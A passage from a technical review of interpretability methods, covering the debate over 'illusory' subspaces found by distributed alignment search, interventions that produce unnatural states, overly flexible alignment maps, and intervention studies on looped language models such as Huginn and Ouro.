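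A successful swap makes the model prefer the repeated name. The main score is

1 − (preference after the swap) / (preference before it),

where the preference is the logarithm of the odds of the right name against the repeated one. A score of 0 means no change, and a score above 100 percent means that the repeated name is now ahead on average.

| What the swap replaced | Loss of preference | Answers flipped |
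|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, the disconnected part is defined exactly. The output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so changes along at least 2,304 directions have no effect on the MLP's output. In the residual stream, every direction can affect some later component, so Makelov and colleagues counted as connected only the 192 directions that the three main name-copying heads read.

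Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, but the residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. The two parts of the MLP direction were similar in length, about 0.65 for the disconnected part and 0.75 for the rest. Swapping the whole MLP state slightly strengthened the original answer.

Larger subspaces behaved the same way. A 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP scored 62 percent and flipped 13 percent of answers. When Makelov and colleagues split each of its directions into the two parts and swapped all 200, the figures dropped to 17 and 2 percent. This corresponds to swapping h1 and h2 separately in the small network. The same procedure changed little in the residual stream.

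In the most informative control, they ran the search on an MLP with random weights and added only the change the swap caused in its output to the real MLP's output. The search found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original one, so the MLP's position in the network was enough to produce the effect, regardless of what the MLP had learned. Any MLP between a part that writes a signal and a part that reads it receives the signal, so some direction inside it will correlate with the signal. Its output matrix can also write almost any vector into the residual stream, so some other direction can reproduce the signal, and DAS only has to combine these two directions.

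A second experiment used facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, in the larger GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction along which a swap should make the model give the other fact's answer. These swaps often worked, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and swapping the whole MLP state hardly changed the model's preference. They also proved that each swap has the same effect on the MLP's output, at the word in question, as a small permanent change to its output matrix. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

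### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard such cases as facts about how networks represent information.

Their main technical argument is that removing the disconnected part can also make the right direction look wrong. In the small network, neither h1 nor the direction (0, −1, 2) affects the output, the latter because 2 · (−1) + 2 = 0. Removing both from the h3 direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping h3 gives an output of 5, but swapping with the shortened vector gives only 1.8.

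This result depends on the vector's length. If we rescale the vector to length one, as the swap formula requires, the output returns to 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. Only one direction, (0, 2, 1), affects this network's output, and every direction with any effect turns into it once we remove the disconnected part and rescale. The check therefore can't distinguish a correct direction from a misleading one here. It is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where up to 768 connected directions remain. Even so, as Wu and colleagues argue, the states that inputs produce can vary along disconnected directions, so a correct direction may have a disconnected part too.

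They also argue that the small network has more than one valid description. After a suitable rotation, it computes

y = x − x + x,

where the first term comes from the sum of h1 and h2, the second from their difference, and the third from h3. Swapping the first term gives the source's x, and so does swapping the third. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice of axes in this example is arbitrary. For GPT-2, however, they think it unlikely that an MLP contains two strong signals that cancel exactly, especially since the same would have to be true of nearly every MLP between two communicating parts.

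In the rest of their reply, Wu and colleagues argue that flipping only 4.2 percent of answers is a failed search, given that the model solves 91.6 percent of the sentences and their own work on Alpaca reached about 85 percent. They also point out that the preference score can be misleading. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5 to 50.25 percent, the score is about 50 percent even though the model behaves almost exactly as before. Makelov and colleagues had defended the score by arguing that several heads carry the signal, so a single part that removes half the preference matters even if it flips few answers. Both points are reasonable, but a 4 percent IIA is not convincing under the scoring rules described earlier.

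The objection to the fact experiment is stronger. Each direction was fitted to a single pair and tested on the same pair, so swapping along it only had to produce one particular answer. Such a result supports at most the trivial algorithm "give the source's answer". This objection doesn't apply to the name experiment, which used new sentences for testing.

Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got much the same results, with an IIA of about 70 percent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 percent in the MLP. The score rose from about 11 percent at the layer's input to 69 percent at its output, mostly through attention. The two groups therefore agree on where the signal is.

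They have also moved closer in other ways. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the original paper. It keeps the word "illusion" but adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether an explanation of the network should include a route that only a swap can activate. For a test of algorithm steps, it shouldn't, because the claim is about what an iteration does in ordinary runs, and a route that is inactive in all of them is no evidence for it.

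### States that no input produces

The misleading swap produced the state (0, 1, −1), and the correct swap of h3 produced (−1, 0, 1). No input leads to either state, so producing a state that no input leads to doesn't by itself show that a swap is misleading.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies how often interventions produce states that don't occur naturally in the network, and when this matters. It proves that swapping coordinates between natural states is guaranteed to produce another natural state only if every combination of the coordinates' values occurs naturally. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, 1.41r from its centre.

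The condition is hard to meet in a network that adds digits. If the rest of the state still holds the previous total and the last digit, only one new total is consistent with them. Swapping in any other total breaks the condition, even if the network never uses the old values again.

Grant and colleagues measured how far the states altered by real methods were from natural states. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance that points in one set must move to match the other set. They tested Boundless DAS on Alpaca and two other methods on Llama-3-8B. One adds the average difference between two groups of states, and the other replaces states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. For all three methods, altered states were farther from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other, even though accuracy was often high.

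#### Harmless departures

A departure d from the natural state x is harmless to a computation ψ if

ψ(x + d) = ψ(x)

for every natural state x under consideration. The simplest case is a change along a disconnected direction, like the leftover −1 in h1 after the correct swap.

Another case is a value that affects the output only through its sign. Suppose it is usually 2 when the total is small and 5 when the total is large. Swapping it between a run with a small total and one with a large total creates an unfamiliar combination, but the value stays positive, so the output doesn't change.

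Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. The misleading swap gives the right output, so its departure is harmless for a claim about the output alone, but not for the claim that h1 and h2 carry the signal in ordinary runs.

#### Departures that open unused pathways

Grant and colleagues give an example with three hidden units, each of which passes on positive values and otherwise gives 0. The network answers A if their sum is above 0 and B if not. There are two natural states for each answer. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the average difference between the A states and the B states:

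| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered states give the answer A, so the intervention looks successful if we check only the answers. A record of the active units shows that the first state gives A only through unit 3, which is silent in all four natural states.

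Such a pathway can also cause errors only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, which becomes more likely as a context value rises. With the first altered B state, the network still outputs A when the context value is 0.7 but switches to C when it is 0.9. No natural state leads to C at either value. In a network that adds digits, the remaining digits are part of the context, so a swap might work when the next digit is small and fail when it is large.

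### Training the swap to stay close

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the DAS loss. For each swap, they collect natural states that have the values the swapped state is supposed to have, and take their average, c. The new term is

L = ½ ‖h* − c‖² − ½ cos(h*, c),

which is small when the swapped state h* is close to c and points in the same direction. The total loss is the DAS loss plus ε · L, where ε sets the weight of the new term.

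On Alpaca, small values of ε reduced the distance from natural states without lowering IIA. In a small artificial task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues applied the term only to the learned subspaces and dropped the DAS loss. The distance along the relevant directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99 percent.

The new term also helped when the subspaces were learned on one group of classes and tested on another. Across 30 trained alignments, those with a larger distance during training tended to have a lower IIA on the new classes, and distance accounted for 73 percent of the variation in IIA. But the alignments came from three training methods, so differences between the methods may explain part of the link.

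Grant and colleagues caution that an unused pathway can still become active when the distance is smaller. The average can also be a poor target. In the three-unit example, averaging the two A states gives 0 for all three units, so the network would answer B. Each average should therefore be taken over similar natural states, such as those from the same position and iteration.

### Checks for a loop

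Nobody seems to have measured how often these problems occur in looped transformers. The checks below follow from the examples and the GPT-2 results, but applying them to looped transformers is an untested inference.

There are two reasons to expect misleading results in recurrent networks. If one iteration writes a total and a later one reads it, the total passes every MLP in between, and each of them could contain a misleading direction. The state may also hold old values that are still readable but no longer usable, as in the graph-walking models described earlier, and these could supply the disconnected part of a misleading direction.

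Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for the subspace in a bottleneck, a place through which all the information must pass, so that no copy of the signal can bypass the swap. In a loop without input re-injection, the states of all positions between two iterations together form a bottleneck, but the state of a single position doesn't. With re-injection, the input provides a second route. A swap in a bottleneck can still mislead, because the three hidden numbers of the small network form a bottleneck and the misleading swap works there.

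#### Remove the part without effect

For a subspace inside an MLP, the experimenter can calculate exactly which directions are disconnected from the output matrix. For the state between iterations, the experimenter has to estimate the disconnected directions by changing the state along one direction at a time, running all remaining iterations and checking whether any later total changes. A direction that the next iteration does not use may still affect a later one, because the residual stream can carry it forward unchanged.

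The experimenter then removes the disconnected part from the learned subspace, rescales what is left to length one, and repeats the swap on held-out pairs. If IIA hardly changes, this explanation becomes unlikely. If IIA drops sharply, the original subspace is suspect, but the network may still store the total elsewhere in the state. A new DAS search restricted to the connected directions would help test this.

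#### Compare with natural states of the same value

In the running example, the swap changes the total after the second step from 8 to 7, while the base run's digits remain 4, 1 and 5. An ordinary run with the same digits that starts at 2 instead of 3 also reaches this total, since 2 + 4 + 1 = 7. The swapped state should match that run's state after the second step, except for any trace of the start digit. The distance between the two states is easiest to judge by comparing it with the usual distances between natural states with a total of 7.

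Grant and colleagues propose a test of whether the remaining difference matters. They find the closest natural states with the intended value, estimate the directions in which these states vary, and treat whatever lies outside those directions as the departure. They then add this departure to other natural states and check whether the output changes.

Checking only the output is not enough, because a misleading swap can leave it unchanged. In the small network, the natural state for x = 1 is (1, 0, 1), and the misleading swap gives (0, 1, −1). The departure is (−1, 1, −2), which changes the output by 2 · 1 − 2 = 0, so an experimenter who checked only the output would consider it harmless. But the swap changes h2 and h3, the parts that affect the output, from 0 and 1 to 1 and −1, while the correct swap gives their natural values of 0 and 1. In a loop, the experimenter should therefore compare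 the active units and attention patterns of the next iteration as well as the answers.

#### Follow the state through further iterations

Suppose we turn the small network into a loop that adds a number at each iteration, without dropping the tens:

h3 ← h3 + 2 · h2 + next number.

The loop copies the new total into h1. It either resets h2 to 0 or keeps it as it is, which makes no difference in ordinary runs because h2 is always 0. The base run starts at −1, the source run at 1, and the next three numbers are 2, 3 and 1. We make the swap before the first addition:

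| Swap | First total | Second total | Third total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| h3, the correct swap | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Misleading direction, loop keeps h2 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Misleading direction, loop resets h2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

If the loop keeps h2, the first total is right, but every further iteration adds another 2. An experimenter who checked only the first total would miss the error, so it helps to make some swaps early and follow them over several iterations, with many different remaining digits in case the error depends on them.

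If the loop resets h2, all the totals are right. After one iteration, the state is the same as after the correct swap, so all later states and outputs are the same too. A loop that settles could remove the difference in a similar way. In such cases, the experimenter can detect the misleading route only by examining the swapped state and the iteration that first processes it.

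## How flexible the mapping to the algorithm may be

Distributed alignment search only finds variables that lie along straight directions in the state. If a network stores the running total in some other way, the search fails and we may reject the right algorithm. A more flexible mapping could find the total, but it could also do the adding itself. We would then find the algorithm in a network that doesn't use it. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

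### Symbols stored by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues found a network whose mechanism a linear search misses. They trained GRUs to read up to nine symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. While repeating, a network receives each of its outputs as its next input. Networks with a state of 48 numbers repeated 95 percent of sequences without error, those with 64 numbers repeated 97 percent, and larger ones repeated practically all.

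They first supposed that each place in the sequence has its own subspace. A version of DAS learned a rotation and assigned each rotated coordinate to one place or to none. Each input pair was built from a target sequence, as described earlier, with each of the target's places equally likely to come from the base or the source. If the target is 3, 4, 1, 5, the base might be 8, 4, 6, 5 and the source 3, 9, 1, 0. Copying the subspaces for the first and third places from the source into the base should then make the network repeat the target.

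Their second hypothesis was that each subspace holds a pair of neighbouring symbols. This would suit a network that sees its own outputs, since it could look for the pair that starts with its last output and give the second symbol of that pair. The table shows how often swaps worked under both hypotheses, and under a third that they tried next:

| Numbers in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
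|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each symbol | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude for each place | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Both linear hypotheses failed in the two smallest networks. To check whether the search can work in a small state, Csordás and colleagues trained other GRUs that don't receive their own outputs as input. In those with a state of 64 numbers, the search for pairs succeeded in 95 percent of cases, so the small state alone doesn't explain the failure.

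The way the gates close suggested another explanation. In the largest network, the gates of different coordinates close sharply at different times, and each group of coordinates keeps the symbol it has just received. In the network with a 64-number state, all the gates close gradually and at the same time, so each symbol enters the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Each symbol therefore sets a direction in the state, with a magnitude determined by its place in the sequence.

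A toy version of this code multiplies the scale by 0.4 at each place. After the symbols 3, 4 and 1, the state is

h = v(3) + 0.4 · v(4) + 0.16 · v(1),

where v gives the vector of a symbol. However long the sequence, the scales after the first add up to less than 0.4 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.67, so the first symbol dominates. The network outputs 3, receives it back as input and subtracts v(3). Now 4 dominates, and so on, like peeling an onion. A rotation can't separate the places, because every place uses the same directions. The code also saves room. Thirty symbols in nine places would otherwise need 270 distinguishable directions, but here 30 are enough.

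To test this hypothesis, they changed the symbol at place j by adding

s(j) · (v(new) − v(old)), with s(j) = g · γʲ + β · j + b,

to the state. They learned the vectors and the four scaling parameters while leaving the GRU unchanged. To turn the 4 in the toy state into a 9, we would add 0.4 · (v(9) − v(4)). In the network with 64 numbers, this worked in 87 percent of cases. When they fixed γ and β at 1, which removes the exponential scaling, accuracy was only 21 percent.

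The new vector comes from a learned table instead of a source run, so this is not quite an ordinary swap. The paper shows, however, that it is equivalent to a swap made after a non-linear map has decoded the state into symbols. Probe results also support the explanation. On the same network, a linear probe recovered 1 percent of sequences and a small feed-forward network 4 percent, but a probe that peels off one symbol at a time recovered 97 percent. Non-linearity alone was therefore not enough, and the probe also needed roughly the right form.

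This code suits only tasks that use the symbols in a fixed order, and the smallest networks were the only ones in which no other description succeeded. It would be of little use to a network that keeps only a running total, but a network that stores its digits until the end might well use it. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no pretrained language model that encodes a variable of an algorithm non-linearly. But most searches have been linear, so they would probably have missed one.

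### Maps that do the computing

The two circuits described earlier, which check whether two pairs of inputs both match or both mismatch, show how a flexible map can go wrong. In both circuits, 1 stands for a match or a yes, and −1 for a mismatch or a no. The stepwise circuit computes p for the first pair and r for the second, then answers q = p · r. The direct circuit computes p and q but doesn't use p to get q.

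Geiger and colleagues point out that a reversible relabelling turns the direct circuit into the stepwise one. Since p · p = 1, we can recover r as p · q and describe the direct circuit by p and r instead of p and q. Suppose p = 1 and q = −1, so r = −1. If we set p to −1, keep r and translate back, q becomes (−1) · (−1) = 1. The answer flips, as it would in the stepwise algorithm, but only because the map changed q when translating back, using a multiplication that the circuit never performs.

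The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if almost any mapping counts, the claim that a physical system carries out a computation becomes trivial. Geiger and colleagues accept that such a claim has meaning only relative to a class of permitted mappings.

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues mentioned earlier, that unlimited maps can fit any algorithm to any network, requires five assumptions:

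1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
3. For every possible answer, each layer has some state that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task has a reversible map that gives it a perfect score on all swaps between inputs, including swaps of several variables at once. Transformers with random weights provably satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.

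The proof builds the map layer by layer. After the second iteration of a looped transformer without re-injection, the inputs produce only countably many states, so the map can give each state new coordinates that each identify the whole input, like a serial number. One coordinate stands for the total, because we can use it to look up the input and work out the total. A leftover coordinate also identifies the input.

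The intervention copies the total's coordinate from the source run into the base run. The result mixes the serial numbers of two inputs, which never happens in an ordinary run, so the map can still assign this mixture to any unused state. The source's number gives a total of 7 and the base's number gives a remaining digit of 5, so the map assigns the mixture to a state from which the network outputs 2. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists, and small changes to the state leave the output the same, so an unused one is always available and the swap succeeds even if the network has never added anything.

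### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one. They compared three kinds of map. With the identity map, interventions swap individual neurons. The linear map is the rotation from DAS, and the third is a reversible residual network (RevNet), whose layers can all be run backwards exactly. Adding layers or width makes a RevNet more flexible.

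On the hierarchical equality task, the linear map's score for the stepwise algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, the score was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps also scored over 80 percent on a network with random weights, where chance is about 50 percent.

The results were even more extreme for the sentences with two names. The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names, and the networks were four Pythia language models. Only the two larger ones learned the task. Yet models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100 percent with a RevNet when their weights were random. These random models can't do the task, so they don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption.

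The largest of the four models began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer RevNet scored almost perfectly throughout training, whereas the linear map improved roughly in step with the model. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify concluding that the model's encoding is linear, though they find the conclusion tempting. In some cases, even the linear map's score was higher than the model's accuracy.

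Another experiment used networks with a known algorithm. The task was to compute

(A and B) or (B and C), which equals B and (A or C),

where A, B and C each say whether two objects match. The two expressions have different intermediate values, so they count as two algorithms. Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to build one of them into a network's second layer, then searched that layer for both:

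| Algorithm built in | Linear map, built-in algorithm | Linear map, other algorithm | RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | About 100% | About 75% | Nearly the same for both |
| B and (A or C) | About 100% | About 65% | About 100% for both |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times, while the RevNet could not distinguish between the algorithms. This is good evidence for restricting the map, although training had built the algorithm into fixed neurons, which are easy for a linear map to find.

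### Several algorithms for one network

More than one algorithm can also pass under ordinary restrictions. Sutter and colleagues report that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit several subspaces of it. Researchers call this a failure of identifiability, because the tests don't single out one explanation.

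The explanations can be compatible, as when one is a less detailed version of the other, but they can also compete. For example, the larger GRUs that repeat sequences pass both the test for separate subspaces and the test for magnitudes. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a mix of scales that fade at different speeds can imitate gates that close one after another. The gates in these networks point to separate subspaces, so evidence from outside the swaps helps to decide between the two explanations.

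Finding a swap for which the two algorithms predict different answers may not settle which one the network uses, because each algorithm comes with its own map, and the map determines what the swap does to the state. "Replace the total" can therefore mean one change under one map and a different change under another, and both predictions can come true. To compare the algorithms fairly, the experimenter should give them the same class of maps, the same number of training pairs and the same size of subspace, and report all their scores, since a score of 95 percent is weak evidence for one algorithm if a rival gets 94.

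### Ways to limit the map

An experimenter with good reason to expect a linear code can allow only linear maps. When there is no such reason, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple map with a lower score and a complex one with a higher score. Researchers faced the same choice with probes and never settled it. They tried measuring how well a probe memorizes random labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and counting how much information it takes to describe the probe. All three methods could also be used on maps.

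Some recent definitions limit the mapping. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector, both from the network to its simplified description and back. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three partial safeguards: each part of the system may belong to only one variable, maps lose points for ignoring real causal influences, and the test changes several variables at once. The third can't help against unrestricted maps, because the theorem already covers swaps of several variables at once.

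#### Linear maps can be too flexible

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that the problem remains even when the map must be linear. They looked for the carried digit in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that gets over 99 percent of two-digit additions right. Adding 27 and 64 gives 91, with a carry. If we replace that carry with "no carry" from 18 + 11, the model should answer 81. Earlier searches with rotations had failed to find a carry variable. The swap worked when the new search added one step after the rotation, an invertible linear map on just two coordinates, which can also stretch and skew them.

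They then moved the state to many points in the plane of these two coordinates. Inputs with and without a carry separated cleanly along one diagonal, but moving the state along it didn't change the answer. Moving the state along the other diagonal changed the answer by 10, but the inputs didn't separate along it. The map had combined a direction that shows the carry with an unrelated one that changes the answer. Removing the plane from the state lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss, but together the two results make a strong case that the model hardly relies on the plane for adding.

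This resembles the misleading directions in GPT-2 but is harder to detect. The second direction in GPT-2 was dormant in ordinary runs, whereas here it can be one that the model normally uses for something else, so the altered state may look natural. The flexible map could even make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10. In Pythia-1B, a flexible map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule.

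Before testing the running total, we could run a control with an algorithm that the network surely doesn't use, such as one that adds 3 to the answer when the total is odd. If maps from the chosen class also score well on that algorithm, a high score for the running total is only weak evidence that the network uses it. Not allowing the map to stretch would help in some cases but not all. Sutter and colleagues prove that even pure rotations can join unrelated directions, though under stricter conditions.

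#### New inputs

A map that works like a lookup table has no entries for unfamiliar inputs, so it should fail on them. In the main experiments with names, the test sentences were new, but the names in them also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, the RevNet could no longer find the algorithm in the largest Pythia model with random weights. In the trained model, the RevNet still scored perfectly, and the linear map did fairly well.

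Another of their experiments shows memorization directly. They searched the equality network for an algorithm that first copies one of the four objects, and no map scored much above 50 percent, although the theorem implies that a perfect one exists. The RevNet couldn't fit the training data when there were 1,280,000 pairs, but it fitted more than 99 percent of the pairs when there were 1,000. So a flexible map's very high training score may just be the result of too few training pairs.

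New inputs are a stricter test if they differ from the old ones in a way that matters for the algorithm. For running addition, we could leave out certain combinations of totals and digits, such as every case of 7 + 5, and test the map on those. But a map that has itself learned to add will pass this test even if the network doesn't add.

### What a loop adds

The proof of the theorem uses a different map in every layer. In a loop, we can require a single map for all iterations, like the shared rotation described earlier, and test it on iterations not used to fit it. This should rule out some false findings. Nobody seems to have tested this yet on trained looped transformers, but a small example shows how it could work.

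Suppose a network stores the start and the three digits as four numbers and adds them only at the very end, this time without dropping the tens. In the base run its state is (3, 4, 1, 5) after every iteration, and in the source run it is (6, 2, 9, 1). The network never holds a running total. Even so, a rotation can find one. After the second iteration, take the direction

v = (1, 1, 1, 0)/√3.

The running total at this point should be 8 for the base input and 17 for the source input. A swap along v adds a third of the difference, 3, to each of the first three numbers, so the base state becomes (6, 7, 4, 5). The network then outputs 22, which is the source's total of 17 plus the remaining 5. The swap produces the correct output for every pair of inputs, as does a swap along (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 after the first iteration. If each iteration can have its own rotation, the hypothesis that the network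 keeps a running total therefore gets a perfect score, even though the network doesn't keep one.

Using a single map for all iterations removes this false finding. The state is the same after the first and second iterations, so the map must give the same value both times and can't give 7 after the first and 8 after the second.

If the state also contains an iteration counter, a non-linear map can use it to determine how many digits to add, and so give the right total every time. The map can also translate swaps correctly by changing the start and leaving the digits alone. A single linear map still fails, because the counter can only shift its output by a fixed amount at each iteration, while the real total grows by whatever digit comes next.

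Testing at unseen depths would not rule out this map either, since its rule works for any number of iterations. It would rule out a map that stores separate tables for the iterations used in fitting, because the later states wouldn't be in any table. A shared map and unseen depths therefore make the test stricter, but it still needs a limit on what the map can compute.

The experimenter can also run the same search before the first iteration, when the network can't have added anything yet. In the example, the direction (1, 1, 1, 0)/√3 already works at that point, so success after the second iteration is no evidence that the network has added anything. The experimenter then needs a more restricted map or a test that distinguishes the total from the stored digits, such as replacing a single stored digit, as described earlier.

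## Tests on language models that reason in hidden states

Most of the networks discussed so far learned a single task that the experimenter had designed to have known intermediate values. Pretrained language models are harder to test. Some, such as Huginn and Ouro, loop over their layers. Others, such as Coconut and CODI, run the whole network several times and feed its last hidden vector back in place of the next input word. Researchers can intervene on all of these because they have the weights or can train the models themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the weights of their leading models, so most outsiders can't swap hidden states in them or check whether they loop.

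### Obstacles in pretrained models

A network that keeps a running total must pass through 7 and 8 in the running example, but ordinary questions can often be answered in more than one way. A model can compute (9 + 8) × 2 by first getting 17, or by first getting 18 and 16, and it may have memorized part of the result. If an experimenter swaps the state thought to encode 17 and the answer doesn't change, that is evidence against only the route through 17.

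A value may also take up several tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn 2,000 calculations of this kind, and it got 19 percent right. To keep their readings simple, they used only the 67 questions that the model answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were two different single digits.

Huginn also has two layers before the loop and two after it. The layers before the loop produce an input that every iteration receives. If they have already computed an intermediate value, the loop receives the old value again after each swap, so the swap can fail even though the model uses that value. The layers after the loop may finish a computation that the loop left incomplete. Ouro-2.6B doesn't have these problems because it applies its entire stack of 48 layers four times.

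The number of iterations varies too. Huginn was trained with a random number of iterations, averaging 32, and users choose the number when they run the model, so the rule of thumb from the group problems (training length divided by training iterations) doesn't predict a single schedule. Each run of Huginn also starts from a random state. The experimenter has to start the altered and unaltered runs from the same state, or a difference between them may come from the start instead of the swap. Ouro has a trained gate that can stop the loop early, so the experimenter should switch it off.

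### What readings from Huginn and Ouro can show

Lu and colleagues looked for steps in Huginn by tracking how highly the output layer ranked the intermediate and final results at each of sixteen iterations. If the model works step by step, the intermediate result should rise first, but both rose quickly in the first few iterations. In most examples, their order in the ranking reversed around the sixth iteration, which might mean that the model uses the intermediate result to revise its answer.

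The comparison token was the word "the". Almost any digit would probably outrank "the" in an arithmetic question, so even the rise of the intermediate result is weak evidence that Huginn computed it. A digit with no role in the question would have been a better control.

The readings also depended on the layer and the method. After the fourth layer of the loop, the logit lens produced words such as "friendships" and "impulse". When Lu and colleagues passed the same state through the two layers that follow the loop before decoding it, they got digits. After the first layer of the loop, the logit lens produced digits and the other method produced words. They report little evidence of step-by-step reasoning but say they can't rule it out, and they suggest swapping states as the next test.

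They also measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When Huginn had to answer directly, increasing the iterations from 4 to 32 raised its score only from 3.1 to 4.9 percent. With written reasoning and 64 iterations, it reached 24.9 percent. So the loop is a poor substitute for written steps on these problems, but the scores don't show how the model solves the few it gets right.

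*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* instead uses the Jacobian lens, which measures how small changes in a state affect a later state, averages this over 1,000 texts, and uses the average to translate the state into words. Its readings look more like steps. Given "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", Ouro's first iteration produced only readings such as "boots" and "footwear", and "Italy" appeared in the second. For an easier question about the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" ranked first by the end of the first iteration. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared by the end of the second iteration, but the answer settled only in the fourth. When Huginn was given a question about the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" became readable by the second or third iteration and stayed readable for the rest of the sixteen.

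This lens can also mislead. When aimed at Ouro's final state, it showed only punctuation in the first three iterations. Lenses aimed at the end of each iteration revealed the concepts it had missed. In Huginn, a lens works only over about two iterations. Concepts seemed to accumulate through the loop when the study used four widely spaced lenses, but with one lens per iteration, the number of concepts stayed roughly level after the first few iterations.

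The lens is built from effects on later states, so it can't detect a value that the model is storing but not yet using. This makes a missing value weak evidence against an algorithm. As with any probe, detecting a value is also only weak evidence that the model uses the algorithm.

### Replacing a concept

The same study also intervened on both models. It took questions whose answer depends on an unstated concept and replaced that concept's direction in the hidden state with the direction of another. If the hidden concept is Italy, for example, replacing it with Japan should change a question about currency from the lira to the yen. The table shows how often the answer changed as predicted in 192 trials:

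| Model and place of the replacement | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Ouro, iterations 2 to 4 | 38% |
| Ouro, iteration 2 only | 21% |
| Ouro, iteration 3 only | 29% |
| Ouro, iteration 4 only | 25% |
| Huginn, late iterations | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer | 42% |

Replacements at a single iteration of Ouro failed for two reasons. In the failed trials, a replacement at iteration 2 alone typically raised the new answer to rank 7, but by the end the new answer had dropped to rank 44 and the original answer had returned to first place. Later iterations had undone the replacement, as in the self-repairing network described earlier. At iteration 4, the original answer was already in first place, and the replacement raised the new answer only to rank 11. Huginn's low score partly reflects low ability, since it answered only 44 percent of the unaltered questions correctly.

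This tests a named intermediate value but not a step at a particular iteration. Each replacement should produce a particular new answer, but the replacement worked best when it covered three iterations at once, and it came from the lens instead of a source run.

Because of repair, deleting only one concept's direction may also make an important iteration look unimportant. When the study did this at Ouro's second iteration, all 42 answers stayed correct. When it deleted the ten directions that best described the state, only 6 stayed correct. Deleting ten random directions left 87 to 97 percent of answers intact across the models.

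In Huginn, the re-injected input works against any change to the state. Besides swapping this input, as described earlier, the study also weakened it. At a quarter of the input's strength or less, even for just the last four of sixteen iterations, the predicted next word changed for all eight prompts. At three quarters of its strength, the word stayed the same for at least seven. These results show that Huginn needs the input throughout, but they don't identify any step of an algorithm.

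### Passing a letter around a ring

Wu and colleagues ran the strongest intervention so far, extending the attention experiments on their graph-walking models to Ouro-2.6B. To get a task with known intermediate values, they wrote a graph walk in plain language. Each prompt contains ten shuffled sentences, such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob", which together describe a ring of ten people. The model must say who has the letter after a given number of transfers.

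Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro for 200 updates on questions with one to four transfers, computing the loss on the answer only after the fourth iteration. They then froze the model and trained a linear change to the state before iterations 2, 3 and 4, using questions with up to eight transfers. On 256 new questions with eight transfers, the model got none right without this change and 251 with it.

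#### Patterns and outputs

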